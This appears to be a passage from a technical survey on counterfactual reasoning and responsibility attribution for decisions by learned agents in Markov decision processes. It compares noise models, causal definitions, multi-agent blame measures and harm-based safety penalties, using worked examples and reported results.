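They illustrate what this rules out with four states. One action leads to states 1 to 4 with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, another with probabilities 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The agent took the first action and reached state 2. A simple program might divide the range from 0 to 1 into adjacent intervals, each as long as one state's probability, and choose the state whose interval contains a randomly drawn number. If the intervals are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the same draw would have led to state 3 under the other action. In the order 1, 2, 4, 3, it would have led to state 4. Counterfactual stability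 excludes state 3, which is a strange answer because the other action makes it less likely and leaves state 2 as likely as before.

The condition is plausible but can fail. Suppose a hidden obstacle blocks either the left or the right lane with equal probability, and a car swerves left and hits it. Swerving right would certainly have been safe. But each swerve leads to a crash with probability 0.5, so if the MDP records only whether the car crashed, the two actions have the same transition probabilities, and the Gumbel-max model implies that the car would have crashed anyway.

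The answer also depends on what a state includes. If the MDP also records the car's lane, the two swerves have no next state in common. The model then treats their outcomes as independent and gives swerving right a 0.5 chance of saving the car. Similarly, in the braking example, the Gumbel-max answer rises from 0.6 to 0.8 if the next state records that a braking car is slower.

### Looking for better decisions in hindsight

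Oberst and Sontag tried the model on a learned policy for treating sepsis, using simulated patients. They estimated an MDP from 1,000 patients but hid blood sugar and diabetes from it. Two standard methods rated the learned policy above the one that had treated the patients, although it was much worse. The Gumbel-max estimate was just as optimistic, but it also showed which patients the learned policy would supposedly have saved. About 10% of the patients had died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under the learned policy. The record of one such patient showed dangerously low blood sugar at times when the learned policy would have stopped treatment. Comparing individual runs thus exposed an error in the MDP, but it did not test the noise model, which remained an assumption.

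*Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez, 2021) uses the same noise model. Given one observed run, its program looks for the sequence of actions with the best expected outcome among those that change at most k of the observed actions. The program adds to each state a count of the changes made so far, then works backwards from the end of the run, comparing the observed action at each step with every other action.

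Tsirtsis and colleagues applied their method to records of 73 patients who had received cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. The states were five levels of severity, and the actions were eleven themes for a weekly session. When up to three actions could be changed, the expected outcome improved by more than 3% for only a fifth of the patients, which suggests that the therapists had mostly chosen well. For one patient it improved by 9.5%. The suggested changes replaced some of this patient's sessions on cognitive restructuring with behavioural activation, particularly when the depression began to worsen again. A clinical psychologist who had worked on the original trial found these changes sensible. Her judgement supports them as general practice, but it can't confirm that this patient would have improved. Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge that the usefulness of their explanations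 depends crucially on the causal model they chose.

### Choosing a noise model for its precision

*Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues, 2021) argues for choosing a noise model by a measurable criterion, since no data can show which model is correct. Its main criterion is low variance in the estimated difference between two actions. Braking lowers the car's crash probability by 0.3 under every noise model, but the variance of the difference on a single run is 0.21 if the two outcomes share luck as far as possible and 0.41 if they are independent. Sharing luck therefore gives an equally precise estimate with only about half as many runs.

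They also prove that Gumbel-max doesn't preserve the observed outcome as often as it could. In the four-state example, state 2 is equally likely under both actions, so a noise model could leave the agent there every time. By their formula, Gumbel-max leaves it there with probability 0.77. No single noise model preserves the outcome as often as possible for every pair of probability distributions, so they train one for the comparisons that matter to the user.

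In a test where the reward rose steadily from state to state, the simple method of adjacent intervals had the lowest variance, at 8.1, compared with 8.8 for the better of the two trained models and 14.0 for Gumbel-max. When the rewards went up and down irregularly, the better of the two trained models had the lowest variance, at 0.21, compared with 0.50 for Gumbel-max and 0.91 for adjacent intervals.

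Every noise model gives the same average effect, so when estimating that average it is reasonable to choose a model for its precision. When assigning blame, the choice of model changes the answer, so precision is a poor reason for choosing one because a precise answer may still be wrong.

### Bounds over every noise model

*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) avoids choosing one noise model by computing the lowest and highest answers that any admissible noise model could give. It represents luck at one step as a list of where every action in every state would lead. The car's four kinds of luck are a small example of such lists. A noise model assigns a probability to each list, and it is admissible if these probabilities reproduce the MDP's transition probabilities.

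Searching all noise models directly is impractical, because even ten states and two actions give 10²⁰ possible lists. Lally and colleagues proved that the search always reduces to short formulas, which give 0.6 and 1 for the car.

Such bounds are often too wide to be useful, and over a long run the uncertainty accumulates. They therefore add two assumptions. One is counterfactual stability. The other, which they call counterfactual monotonicity, has two parts:

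- Observing an outcome must not make it less likely under another action than the MDP says.
- If an outcome was possible but did not happen, this must not make it more likely under another action.

Given that the car crashed, the probability that it would still have crashed with braking must therefore be at least 0.2. The probability that braking would have saved it is then at most 0.8, which narrows the range to between 0.6 and 0.8. A range remains because Lally and colleagues apply stability only to the step that was observed. Oberst and Sontag require it for every step that might have been observed, which leaves only 0.6 when there are two outcomes.

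Gumbel-max violates the new assumption in some cases. In one example, the agent reached state 1 but could have reached state 0 or state 2 with equal probability. Under the MDP, an agent starting from state 1 instead would reach state 0 with probability 0.4 and state 2 with probability 0.6. Gumbel-max changes these probabilities to 0.35 and 0.65, although nothing in the observation favours state 2. With both assumptions, the bounds stay at exactly 0.4 and 0.6.

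For the hidden obstacle, though, the added assumptions give the wrong answer. They set both bounds on the chance that swerving right would have saved the car to 0, when the true chance is 1. Without the assumptions, the bounds are 0 and 1, which is correct but uninformative. Lally and colleagues let users drop the assumptions where an expert considers them wrong.

In their experiments, they used the bounds to work out what an agent should have done on an observed run to get a good result even under the least favourable noise model, and compared this policy with one based on Gumbel-max. The table gives the average width of the bounds over 20 observed runs, and each policy's average reward in the worst case over 100 runs.

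| Environment | Width without assumptions | Width with both | Worst-case reward, policy from bounds | Worst-case reward, Gumbel-max policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, more predictable | 0.100 | 0.082 | 346 | 304 |
| Grid, less predictable | 0.646 | 0.552 | −81 | −230 |
| Frozen Lake (navigation) | 0.359 | 0.307 | 37 | 3 |
| Sepsis | 0.140 | 0.138 | 1,660 | −85 |
| Aircraft | 0.190 | 0.180 | −99 | −221 |

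The comparison favours the policy from the bounds, which was designed for the worst case. The Gumbel-max policy sometimes did better on average, for example after a sepsis run that had ended in catastrophe. For blame, the widths of the bounds matter more than this comparison. In the less predictable grid, they average more than 0.5 even with both assumptions, so the MDP does little to determine what another action would have led to. Computing the bounds was 4 to 251 times faster than sampling from the Gumbel-max model.

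### When the probabilities come from data

The bounds so far assume that the MDP's probabilities are known exactly. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) extends them to probabilities estimated from recorded runs. It puts a confidence interval around each probability and computes bounds that cover every MDP within the intervals and every noise model that satisfies its two assumptions.

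Suppose the data show only that the car crashes with probability 0.45 to 0.55 without braking and 0.15 to 0.25 with it. The chance that braking would have prevented the crash then lies between 0.44 and 0.85, compared with 0.6 to 0.8 when the probabilities are known exactly.

More data narrow the bounds only up to a point. In the more predictable grid, Lally and colleagues estimated the reward an optimal policy would have earned, whose true average is 333. The bounds were 183 and 398 with 10,000 recorded runs, and 241 and 389 with a million. Even with known probabilities, they averaged 249 and 387, because no amount of data can reveal the noise model.

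They then look for the smallest number of changed actions that guarantees a chosen expected reward in the worst case. In one run, the agent walked into a fire. Changing one action avoided the fire on most alternative runs, but none of these reached the goal. With two changes, over 60% did. Gumbel-max often gave a smaller number of changes than the worst case required, so degrees of responsibility calculated from its numbers would be higher.

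Policies computed from 100,000 recorded runs did almost as well in the worst case as those computed from the exact probabilities. In Frozen Lake, for example, they earned 34.6, compared with 34.7 for the policies computed from exact probabilities and −4.8 for the Gumbel-max policies. In aircraft control, they earned −24.6, compared with −11.1 and −78.3 respectively.

Lally and colleagues describe these sets of changes as a robust counterpart to actual causes. Identifying an actual cause requires a known causal model and context. They have neither, so they require the expected outcome to improve under every model they consider. Their test is stricter in one respect, because a decision can have caused a failure even if no alternative was guaranteed to do well. Braking guarantees the car a 60% chance of safety. An investigator who demanded 70% would find no sufficient change, although braking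 may well have prevented the crash.

### What a fixed random seed assumes

A simulator seems to offer a way around the problem. Its random numbers come from a generator that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. An investigator can therefore keep the seed, change the action and run the case again. But this selects a noise model too, and incidental details of the code determine which one. Here are three ways to program the braking example:

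- The simulator draws a number u between 0 and 1 and reports a crash if u is below the crash probability. Braking then prevents the crash when u is between 0.2 and 0.5, which is 60% of the cases that crash without braking.
- The code for braking first draws another number, perhaps for the sound of the tyres, and uses the next one to decide whether the car crashes. That number is independent of the original draw, so braking prevents 80% of the crashes.
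- The code for braking lists the safe outcome first and reports a crash only if u is at least 0.8. Braking then prevents every crash that happened without it.

All three programs have the same crash probabilities, and each gives a plain yes or no for a particular seed. The investigator cannot tell from the result that it depends on the code. In the program with the extra draw, every later random number also shifts by one place, so events unrelated to braking may change.

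If the crash happened in the simulator, the rerun correctly shows what that program would have done. Whether the answer also applies to a real car depends on whether the random numbers stand for something physical. A gust of wind or a patch of ice is usually the same whether or not the car brakes, so it makes sense to keep it fixed in the rerun. A programmer can give each source of randomness its own sequence of random numbers, so that an extra draw from one sequence doesn't change the others.

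### Putting all chance into the context

Halpern handles chance by moving it into the context. In a passage of his 2016 book that Rosenberg and Glymour quote, he converts a model with probabilistic equations into a set of deterministic models, each with a probability. He then applies the ordinary definition of actual cause to each model and adds up the probabilities of those in which A is a cause of B. The definition stays the same, and chance affects only the probability that A was a cause of B. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) likewise defines a probabilistic causal model as a deterministic model with a probability distribution over contexts.

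For the car, each kind of luck is a context. Not braking is a but-for cause of the crash if the car crashes only without braking, but not if it crashes either way. Given the crash, the probability that not braking caused it is 0.6, 0.8 or 1, depending on the noise model. Halpern's approach assesses this particular crash, whereas Fenton-Glynn's definition compares the probabilities of crashing with and without the suspected cause. But Halpern's approach needs probabilities for the contexts, which the MDP does not supply. The modeller has to justify them separately, just as Halpern expects the modeller to justify the choice of variables.

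Rosenberg and Glymour object that Halpern's approach to chance inherits the faults of his deterministic definition. In their example, a gang leader orders an obedient subordinate to join him in shooting a victim, and either shot is enough to kill. Under the 2015 version of the definition, the leader's action is a cause by itself, because without it neither would have shot, and the subordinate's shot is not part of any cause. If the subordinate obeys only with some probability, his shot is still not part of a cause in any context in which he shoots, so the probability that it was a cause is 0. Rosenberg and Glymour find this morally intolerable. The 2005 version avoids this result, since the death would depend on the subordinate's shot if the leader had done nothing, which gives the shot a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

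Some questions of blame can be answered without choosing a noise model. For example, it is more likely than not that the decision not to brake caused the crash, because even the lowest figure, 0.6, is above one half. The same is true whenever a decision more than doubles the risk, since (p − q)/p is then greater than 1/2.

It is much harder to judge whether the robot's speed on the ice caused the crash. The crash probability is 0.3 at either speed, so the chance that going slowly would have prevented the crash may be anything from 0 to 1. Speed was not a cause if the same patches of ice make the robot slide at both speeds, but it was a cause if the robot slides on some patches only when going fast and on others only when going slowly. The MDP is consistent with both cases, so deciding between them requires knowing how the robot's wheels grip the ice.

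## Whether an agent's later decisions may be held fixed

Even if we knew every random outcome in a run, we would still have to decide how to test whether an early decision caused the violation. Changing that decision changes the states that follow, and the policy responds to those states. We can hold the later decisions at what they actually were, but then we test a run that the policy would never produce. If we let them change instead, we attribute their effects to the early decision.

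Take the agent that never brakes and crashes because it needed to brake at least twice. When its three decisions were independent, each missed braking had degree of responsibility 1/2. Now suppose the second decision copies the first:

B1 = 0, B2 = B1, B3 = 0

If we change B1 to 1, B2 also becomes 1 because the policy copies the first decision, so the agent brakes twice and does not crash. The first missed braking is now a but-for cause, with degree of responsibility 1. The other two stay at 1/2, because changing either of them alone leaves the agent one braking short. If we hold B2 at 0, changing B1 alone does not prevent the crash, and the degree for B1 falls back to 1/2.

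Halpern's 2015 definition allows all, some or none of the agent's later decisions to be held at their actual values. *AUDITA* (2026), a system for auditing failures of autonomous agents, applies this definition to the messages the agents exchange. It first discards any message whose effects did not reach the failure. It then looks for messages that, if changed, would have prevented the failure with certain other messages held fixed, even if an agent would have replied differently to the changed message.

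### The bodyguard and the assassin

Philosophers have studied this problem through examples called bogus prevention. In the basic version, an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee, a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway, and the victim survives. Under the older Halpern-Pearl definitions, the antidote is a cause of the survival because the victim would have died without it if the coffee had been poisoned.

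Halpern and Hitchcock point out in *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) that this case has the same equations as a forest fire that either lightning or a match could have started alone. The equations therefore cannot explain why the match seems to be a cause and the antidote does not. They explain the difference by how normal the relevant worlds are. The antidote matters only in a world with poison and no antidote, and they do not consider that world at least as normal as the actual one. Some readers objected that poisoning a drink is not unusual for an assassin.

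Under the 2015 definition, the antidote is only part of a cause, together with the assassin's restraint. Halpern also discusses a variant in which the assassin poisons the coffee only if the bodyguard has added the antidote, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. The bodyguard adds the antidote, the assassin adds the poison, and the victim survives. All three versions of the definition count the antidote as a cause of survival, because the victim dies if we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote. Yet without the antidote there would have been no poison. Halpern concedes that no version handles this case alone. He again appeals to normality, since an assassin who poisons coffee without the antidote contradicts the story.

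That reply is awkward for learned agents, because any change to a decision departs from a deterministic policy, including the changes we most want to test. The standard of normality would have to come from something other than the policy, such as a description of how the agent ought to behave.

### What the agent knew when it acted

*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) proposes determining which decisions count by the information used to make them. It considers an MDP with several agents, each of which observes only part of the state. Each agent has an information state, which contains whatever its policy uses to choose an action, such as its memory of earlier observations.

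They turn this process into a causal model with four kinds of equations:

- The state depends on the previous state and the agents' previous actions.
- The observations depend on the state.
- An agent's information state depends on its previous information state, its previous action and its new observation.
- Its action depends on its information state.

Each equation also has its own noise variable, which Triantafyllou and colleagues model with Gumbel-max in their experiments. When a test changes an action, agents that act later respond to the change through their information states. A single learned policy is the special case with one agent.

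Two examples show why neither simple rule about later decisions is enough. In the first, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and does so unless it is already poisoned. He poisons it at the first chance and the victim dies. If we change only his first decision and let the second react, he poisons the water at the second chance and the victim still dies. The victim survives only if we set both decisions to "no poison", so the but-for test names "poison at the first chance and no poison at the second" as the cause. This oddly blames the death in part on a moment when he did nothing. If we instead hold the second decision fixed at "no poison", as Halpern's 2015 definition allows, the first poisoning alone is the cause.

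In the second example, a bodyguard can put an antidote in the victim's water or wine. The assassin watches and poisons the other drink. The bodyguard chooses the water, so the assassin poisons the wine and the victim dies. If we hold the assassin's choice fixed, putting the antidote in the wine would have saved the victim, so the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death under the 2015 definition. Triantafyllou and colleagues reject this, because the assassin would have poisoned the other drink whatever the bodyguard did. In this example, it is better to let the later decision change in response to the earlier one.

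From these examples they derive two requirements:

- **Counterfactual eligibility.** An action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information state at that point in the changed run. The assassin's inaction at his second chance fails this test, because in the changed run he finds the water unpoisoned.
- **Actual cause-witness minimality.** No smaller set of actions may do the work of the cause and its contingency together. The bodyguard's choice fails, because it needs the assassin's choice as a contingency and changing the assassin's choice alone would have saved the victim.

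The new definition starts with a but-for cause, a minimal set of actions that would have changed the outcome if we had set them differently. The actions in this set whose information state is the same in the changed run form the cause, and the rest form the contingency. In the first example, the cause is the first poisoning, and the contingency is "no poison at the second chance". In the second example, only the assassin's choice is a cause.

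Triantafyllou and colleagues also explain why normality does not solve the second example. Since the assassin can see the antidote, a world where he puts the poison in the same drink as the antidote is less normal than the actual one. But the victim survives only in that kind of world, so if we exclude it, the death has no cause, although the assassin plainly caused it. Someone could reply that normality should reflect how people ought to behave, which would make a world where the victim lives more normal. The result would then depend on that standard of behavior as much as on the definition of cause.

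### Problems with the new definition

The new definition does not resolve Halpern's variant, in which the assassin poisons the coffee only if it contains an antidote, because this case has the same structure as the repeated poisoning. In the repeated poisoning, the victim dies if the assassin acts at the first chance or the second, and he acts at the second exactly when he did not act at the first. In Halpern's variant, the victim survives if there is an antidote or no poison, and there is no poison exactly when there is no antidote. The information states also change in the same way. A definition that makes the first poisoning a cause of death must therefore make the antidote a cause of survival, a result that Triantafyllou and colleagues themselves call unexpected.

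A second problem arises when a policy takes continuous measurements as input. Suppose the agent that never brakes can see its own speed and, as in the earlier version, no decision copies another. Preventing the crash requires changing two decisions, and the earlier change always lowers the speed the agent sees at the later decision. The later decision therefore counts as part of the contingency, even though this policy would not brake at any speed. The first two failures to brake can still be causes, each with degree 1/2, but the third cannot, because another change always precedes it. All three failures contributed equally, so it would be better to test whether the agent's decision would have changed than whether its information would have.

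The definition also allows only actions as causes and contingencies. It therefore cannot hold fixed that Billy's rock missed the bottle, and it treats Suzy and Billy alike.

### Sharing responsibility among reacting agents

The Chockler-Halpern degree creates a perverse incentive when agents react to their own earlier actions, because it can make a more persistent killer less responsible. If the assassin would have poisoned the water only at his first chance, he has degree 1. If he would have tried again, preventing the death takes two changes, so his degree falls to 1/2.

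Triantafyllou and colleagues correct this by leaving an agent's own actions out of the contingency when they count. For each cause and contingency, an agent's score is

m / (number of actions in the cause and contingency − w),

where m is the number of the agent's actions in the cause and w is the number of its actions in the contingency. Both assassins then score 1. The agent's degree of responsibility is a weighted average of these scores over all the causes. One choice of weights counts each distinct cause once. Others also count the different replacement actions, the different contingencies, or how much the outcome would have improved. This partly answers the objection of Baier and colleagues that the Chockler-Halpern degree ignores how many ways there were to prevent the outcome.

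For a single learned policy, however, the formula always gives 1, because every action belongs to the same agent. To compare the policy's decisions, an engineer would have to treat each one as a separate agent. The decision to poison at the first chance would then have degree 1/2 again, because the second decision would belong to a different agent.

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the definitions on a team version of the card game Goofspiel. Each player starts with cards numbered from 1 to N. In each round, a prize card is turned up, every player plays one card, and the team with the higher total wins the prize. Two agents with simple hand-written rules played against two partly random opponents. For each N from 4 to 8, a program searched for causes of 50 games the agents failed to win, looking at no more than four actions at a time.

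With six cards each, the two agents make 12 decisions in a game. The table shows what happened in at least half of these games.

| Definition | Actions that violate counterfactual eligibility | Causes that violate minimality |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | 3 or more | None, by definition |
| Halpern's 2015 definition | 2 or more | 4 or more |

Most of the games had at least 13 causes. When Triantafyllou and colleagues corrected the violations, the changes in the two agents' degrees of responsibility added up to between 50% and 112% in the most affected game, depending on the measure. A typical change was smaller. Enforcing the minimality requirement changed the Chockler-Halpern degree in only one of the 250 games, but that degree was the most sensitive to enforcing the eligibility requirement.

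These figures show that the definitions often disagree in ordinary sequences of decisions, not only in philosophers' examples. But the "violations" are of requirements that the new definition was built to meet, so the older definitions may be wrong less often than the figures suggest.

The exhaustive search is slow, and it assumes that the context is known. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) replaces it with a tree search that adds one changed action at a time. Once a set of changes alters the outcome, the program stops extending it, because no larger set containing it could be minimal. For the card games Euchre and Spades with ten cards each, the tree search found the exact degrees of responsibility within 420,000 and 350,000 simulated steps. An exhaustive search of one game could take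 more than 10 billion steps for Euchre and 6 billion for Spades.

The degrees were harder to estimate when the luck was unknown. The program drew ten possible contexts for each game from the Gumbel-max model and averaged the results. In more than three quarters of the runs, no agent's degree was off by more than 0.25. More computing time would not remove the remaining error, because the record of a game contains too little information about the luck behind it.

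### Measuring how much the reactions contribute

Later work measures a decision's effects both with later decisions held fixed and with later decisions allowed to react. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) simulates an AI system that recommends treatments for sepsis and a clinician who can override them. A different recommendation might have saved the patient because the treatment was better, or only because it would have prompted the clinician to step in. A simple counterfactual test assigns the AI the same blame in both cases.

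To separate them, they compare three versions of the run:

1. The AI makes the alternative recommendation, and everyone reacts.
2. The run happens as it actually did.
3. The AI keeps to its actual recommendations, but the clinician acts as in the first version.

The difference between the last two is the effect that passes through the clinician. In one setting, close to 40% of the alternative recommendations that would have raised the chance of success by more than 0.8 had an effect greater than 0.75 through the clinician alone. A test that held the clinician's decisions fixed would not detect this effect.

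The calculation needs a noise model, and the paper's model puts the possible outcomes in a fixed order, as in the method of adjacent intervals. In a test where the correct order was known, using a wrong one could cause large errors.

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) splits the total effect of an action into a part that passes through later decisions and a part that passes through the environment. In one simulated case, treatment failed after the clinician accepted the AI's recommendation at step 10. Overriding it would have given an 82% chance of success. Of this effect, 45.6% came from how the AI and the clinician would have acted afterwards, and 54.4% from the patient's condition.

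They suggest using such figures to assign blame. The clinician could perhaps have foreseen how the patient would respond, but not how an unfamiliar AI system would. Leaving out the part of the effect that passes through the AI gives the clinician 73.5% of the blame.

The two parts are not as separate as these percentages suggest. Return to the agent whose second decision copies its first, with the third decision always 0:

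| First decision | Second decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No braking | No braking, as actually happened | Crash |
| Braking | Braking, because it copies the first | No crash |
| Braking | No braking, held fixed | Crash |
| No braking | Braking, as if the first had braked | Crash |

Braking at the first point prevents the crash, so its total effect is 1. But it has no effect when the second decision is held fixed, and the second decision's reaction has no effect by itself, so the two parts add up to 0. Triantafyllou and colleagues recognise that such effects need not add up to the total, and they measure the environment's part in reverse. They start from the run with both brakings and remove the first while keeping the second. This causes the crash, so they attribute the whole effect to the environment and none to the policy's reaction. Removing the second braking instead would give the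 opposite answer, so the split depends on a convention when decisions work only in combination.

### Which alternative action to compare with

Testing whether an action was a cause also requires an alternative action to compare it with. The Halpern-Pearl definition accepts any available action as the alternative, so sensible behaviour can count as a cause. Suppose a tree falls on a car driving at the speed limit. At twice the speed, the car would already have passed the tree, so driving at the limit was a but-for cause of the accident, even though an engineer would not want to change it.

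Comparing the action with what a safe policy would have done avoids this, as in Niu and colleagues' method for dividing responsibility among agents. Their method also lets the safe policy make all the later decisions, which can change how responsibility is divided. If the agent that never brakes misses its first chance, a safe policy could still avoid the crash by braking at the other two. If it misses the second chance as well, a crash is certain. The second omission therefore gets all the responsibility, whereas the Chockler-Halpern degree gives each omission 1/2. Niu and colleagues' method finds the last point at which the agent could have recovered, which helps someone designing an emergency brake but is less useful for finding out why the agent got into trouble.

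Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024), in *Do No Harm*, use a comparison of this kind in training. Standard methods penalise an agent for every violation of a safety limit, including violations it could not have avoided. The penalty can then keep growing and make learning unstable. Vaskov and colleagues penalise only harm, defined for one realisation of luck as

max(0, agent's violation − max(0, default policy's violation)).

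The default is a simple safe policy that takes over from the same state, ideally with the same random events. A violation is the worst later breach of the safety limit, and is positive if the agent breaks the limit. Matching the random events matters because harm may not show up in averages. If the agent crashes only on slippery roads and the default crashes equally often but only on dry ones, their average violations are the same, yet the agent causes harm on slippery roads.

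The experiments used a rover trained to drive round a U-shaped track with uncertain grip, and a lorry trained to park its trailer. The rover's default was to brake hard and steer towards the centre of the track, and the lorry's was to brake hard without turning the wheel. The table compares four training methods over 20,000 starting positions. Success means reaching the goal safely from a position where the default would have kept the vehicle safe.

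| Penalty in training | Rover: harm | Rover: success | Lorry: harm | Lorry: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any violation (an existing method) | 6% | 95% | 18% | 90% |
| Average violation compared with the default's | 5% | 97% | 14% | 90% |
| Amount of harm | 5% | 96% | 11% | 93% |
| Probability of harm | 2% | 99% | 17% | 93% |

A different harm penalty gave the best result in each task. Vaskov and colleagues explain that the lorry's probability of harm was difficult to reduce in training because the lorry had to brake at exactly the maximum rate to cause no harm. The extra calculations increased training time by 5% for the rover and 25% for the lorry.

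If both the agent and a weak default would have hit an obstacle, the harm is 0 even if steering round it would have been easy. This matters for the lorry because the trained policies stayed safe from some positions where braking in a straight line would have failed. Vaskov and colleagues note that a default with evasive steering would reduce this gap, and they leave learned defaults for future work.

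Herlau (2022), in *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation*, trains an agent directly not to be the cause of harm. The agent's task is to camp in a dry forest. Camping at a safe site earns 10 points. Camping at an unsafe site, which is easier to reach, earns 20 but sets the forest on fire. A fire subtracts 100 points. A pyromaniac will eventually burn down the forest anyway, so an ordinary agent learns to camp at the unsafe site and scores −80 instead of −90.

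Herlau's method uses the 2005 definition to find the causes of the fire, and then estimates how far the agent could control each of them. Blame for an event is

1 − (expected time until the event after the agent's action) / (longest expected time if the agent tries to delay it).

Herlau therefore compares the agent's action with whichever action would postpone the event the longest. Herlau measures time instead of probability because an agent that burns the forest first also stops the pyromaniac from burning it, so under a probability measure the agent would appear to control the pyromaniac. The penalty for the fire is multiplied by the agent's highest blame for any of the fire's causes.

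The agent learned to camp safely and scored −90. It estimated its blame at 0.99 for unsafe camping and 0.002 for the pyromaniac's fire. When its actions sometimes failed, the estimates were 0.74 and 0.016.

This is a small test of an idea, and Herlau supplied the causal model by hand. The model assumes that a later decision stays the same when an earlier one changes. If the agent starts the fire, the episode ends before the pyromaniac acts, so the model records that he did nothing. The test then changes the agent's choice of campsite but keeps the pyromaniac inactive, although he would have burned down the forest later. Unsafe camping is a but-for cause of the fire only because of this assumption.

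## Whether the tests need a finite transition model

Herlau could write a causal model of the forest by hand because the model needs only a few variables. A driving policy responds to continuous positions and speeds, so nobody can list all the states it could encounter and the probabilities of moving between them. Whether causal tests still work for such a policy depends on which parts of that list they need.

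### Five separate demands

A method that seems to need a finite transition model may need only some of the following:

- finitely many variables, so that a program can try every set of them
- finitely many values for each variable, so that it can try every alternative
- known transition probabilities
- a simulator that can restart from the same state with the same luck
- a noise model

A finite MDP supplies the variables, values and probabilities. A simulator can replace it for testing particular changes. The modeller has to add the noise model separately.

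| Method | Finitely many variables | Finitely many values | Transition probabilities | Resettable simulator | Noise model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer and colleagues, marked values | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Leitner-Fischer and Leue, causality checking | Yes | Yes | Only to weigh the causes | No | No |
| Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, recorded runs | Yes | Recorded values only | No | No | No |
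| Rafieioskouei and colleagues, random systems | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Lu and colleagues, controller repair | After dividing inputs into cells | After dividing outputs into cells | No | Yes | No |
| Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, obstacles | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Pouget and colleagues, ranking | After merging similar states | Yes | No | Any simulator | No |
| Baier and colleagues, raised probabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
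| Baier and colleagues, Shapley values of states | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Niu and colleagues, shares of agents | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Oberst and Sontag, Gumbel-max | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lally and colleagues, bounds | Yes | Yes | Yes, or intervals | No | No, the bounds cover many |
| Triantafyllou and colleagues, information states | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Vaskov and colleagues, harm | Yes | No | No | Yes | Implied by reusing random events |

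Finitely many variables are the only demand that all these methods share, and two of them meet it only by simplifying the problem.

### What the definition itself requires

AC1 to AC3 require a set of variables and a way to determine, for every intervention, whether the outcome would still occur. They do not refer to states or probabilities. A run of bounded length has finitely many variables even if its states are continuous. The car in the valley has a position, a velocity and an action at each of up to 110 steps, so it has at most 330 variables. A deterministic simulator can compute the outcome under each intervention.

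Standard structural-equations models allow only finitely many variables, each with finitely many values (Halpern and Peters, 2021, *Reasoning About Causal Models With Infinitely Many Variables*). But a bounded run has a minimal cause even if its variables have infinitely many values. Suppose that changing some set of variables prevents the crash. This set is finite, so it has finitely many subsets, and at least one subset that prevents the crash when changed contains no smaller subset that does.

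Continuous values matter when a program has to show that something is not a cause, because the program cannot try every alternative. Suppose a car can steer up to 30 degrees either way, and only angles between 11.2 and 11.3 degrees take it through a gap. A hundred randomly chosen angles would all fall outside that range with probability (599/600)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.85.

This limits what a simulator can establish about minimality. If changing one decision prevents the crash, that decision is a minimal cause, because it has no smaller part. If the program had to change two decisions to prevent the crash, AC3 also requires that no change to either one alone would have been enough, and with continuous actions there are infinitely many such changes to test. For the same reason, a simulator cannot prove that a crash had no cause among a given set of decisions.

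A simulator also cannot prove claims about all runs. If a thousand random runs end safely, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the crash probability is below about 0.3%, but not that it is zero.

Such proofs are also possible without a finite model. Suppose we know that turning the wheel by one more degree changes the car's clearance from the obstacle by at most 10 centimetres, counting any overlap as negative clearance. The program tries 31 angles, two degrees apart, so every possible angle is within one degree of a tested one. If the car overlaps the obstacle by more than 10 centimetres in all 31 runs, no angle would have avoided the crash. The proof depends on a reliable bound on the car's motion, as Kresse and colleagues' repair method does. It also requires many more runs when several decisions can change, since three decisions already require 31³ = 29,791 runs.

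Limiting the length of the run also has a drawback. If the outcome is "a crash within 110 steps", a change that only postpones the crash to step 111 counts as preventing it. If the outcome is "a crash at any time", simulation can show that a change prevents it only if the new run reaches a permanently safe state, such as a parked car with its engine off.

### Unbounded runs and continuous time

With infinitely many variables, the structural equations may not determine what happens. *Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables* (Peters and Halpern, 2021) gives the example X₁ = X₂, X₂ = X₃ and so on. These equations hold whether the variables are all 0 or all 1. Continuous time creates a similar problem because no moment comes immediately before another.

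Dividing time into short steps avoids this, but Peters and Halpern point out that the modeller must then choose a step length and check that the results do not depend on it. The degree of responsibility often does depend on it, because shorter steps split one failure to brake into more decisions.

Peters and Halpern define a generalised causal model without equations, as any rule that takes a context and an intervention and returns the possible outcomes. A simulator with fixed random numbers therefore counts as a causal model, even if nobody can read its equations. The modeller also specifies which interventions are allowed, and AC2 may use only those. This suits a simulator that can force an action but cannot hold another car in place. But the restriction can change what counts as a cause. For example, if we may not hold fixed that Billy's rock missed the bottle, Suzy's throw is only part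 of a cause.

In one example, differential equations describe an electrical circuit whose capacitor breaks down if its charge exceeds 6. Without intervention, this happens just after time 4. Removing the charge at time 4 only delays the breakdown, but setting the current to zero then prevents it. After that, the charge repeats the same cycle every 12.6 units of time, so checking one cycle proves that the capacitor never breaks down. The proof covers an infinitely long run without using a finite list of states.

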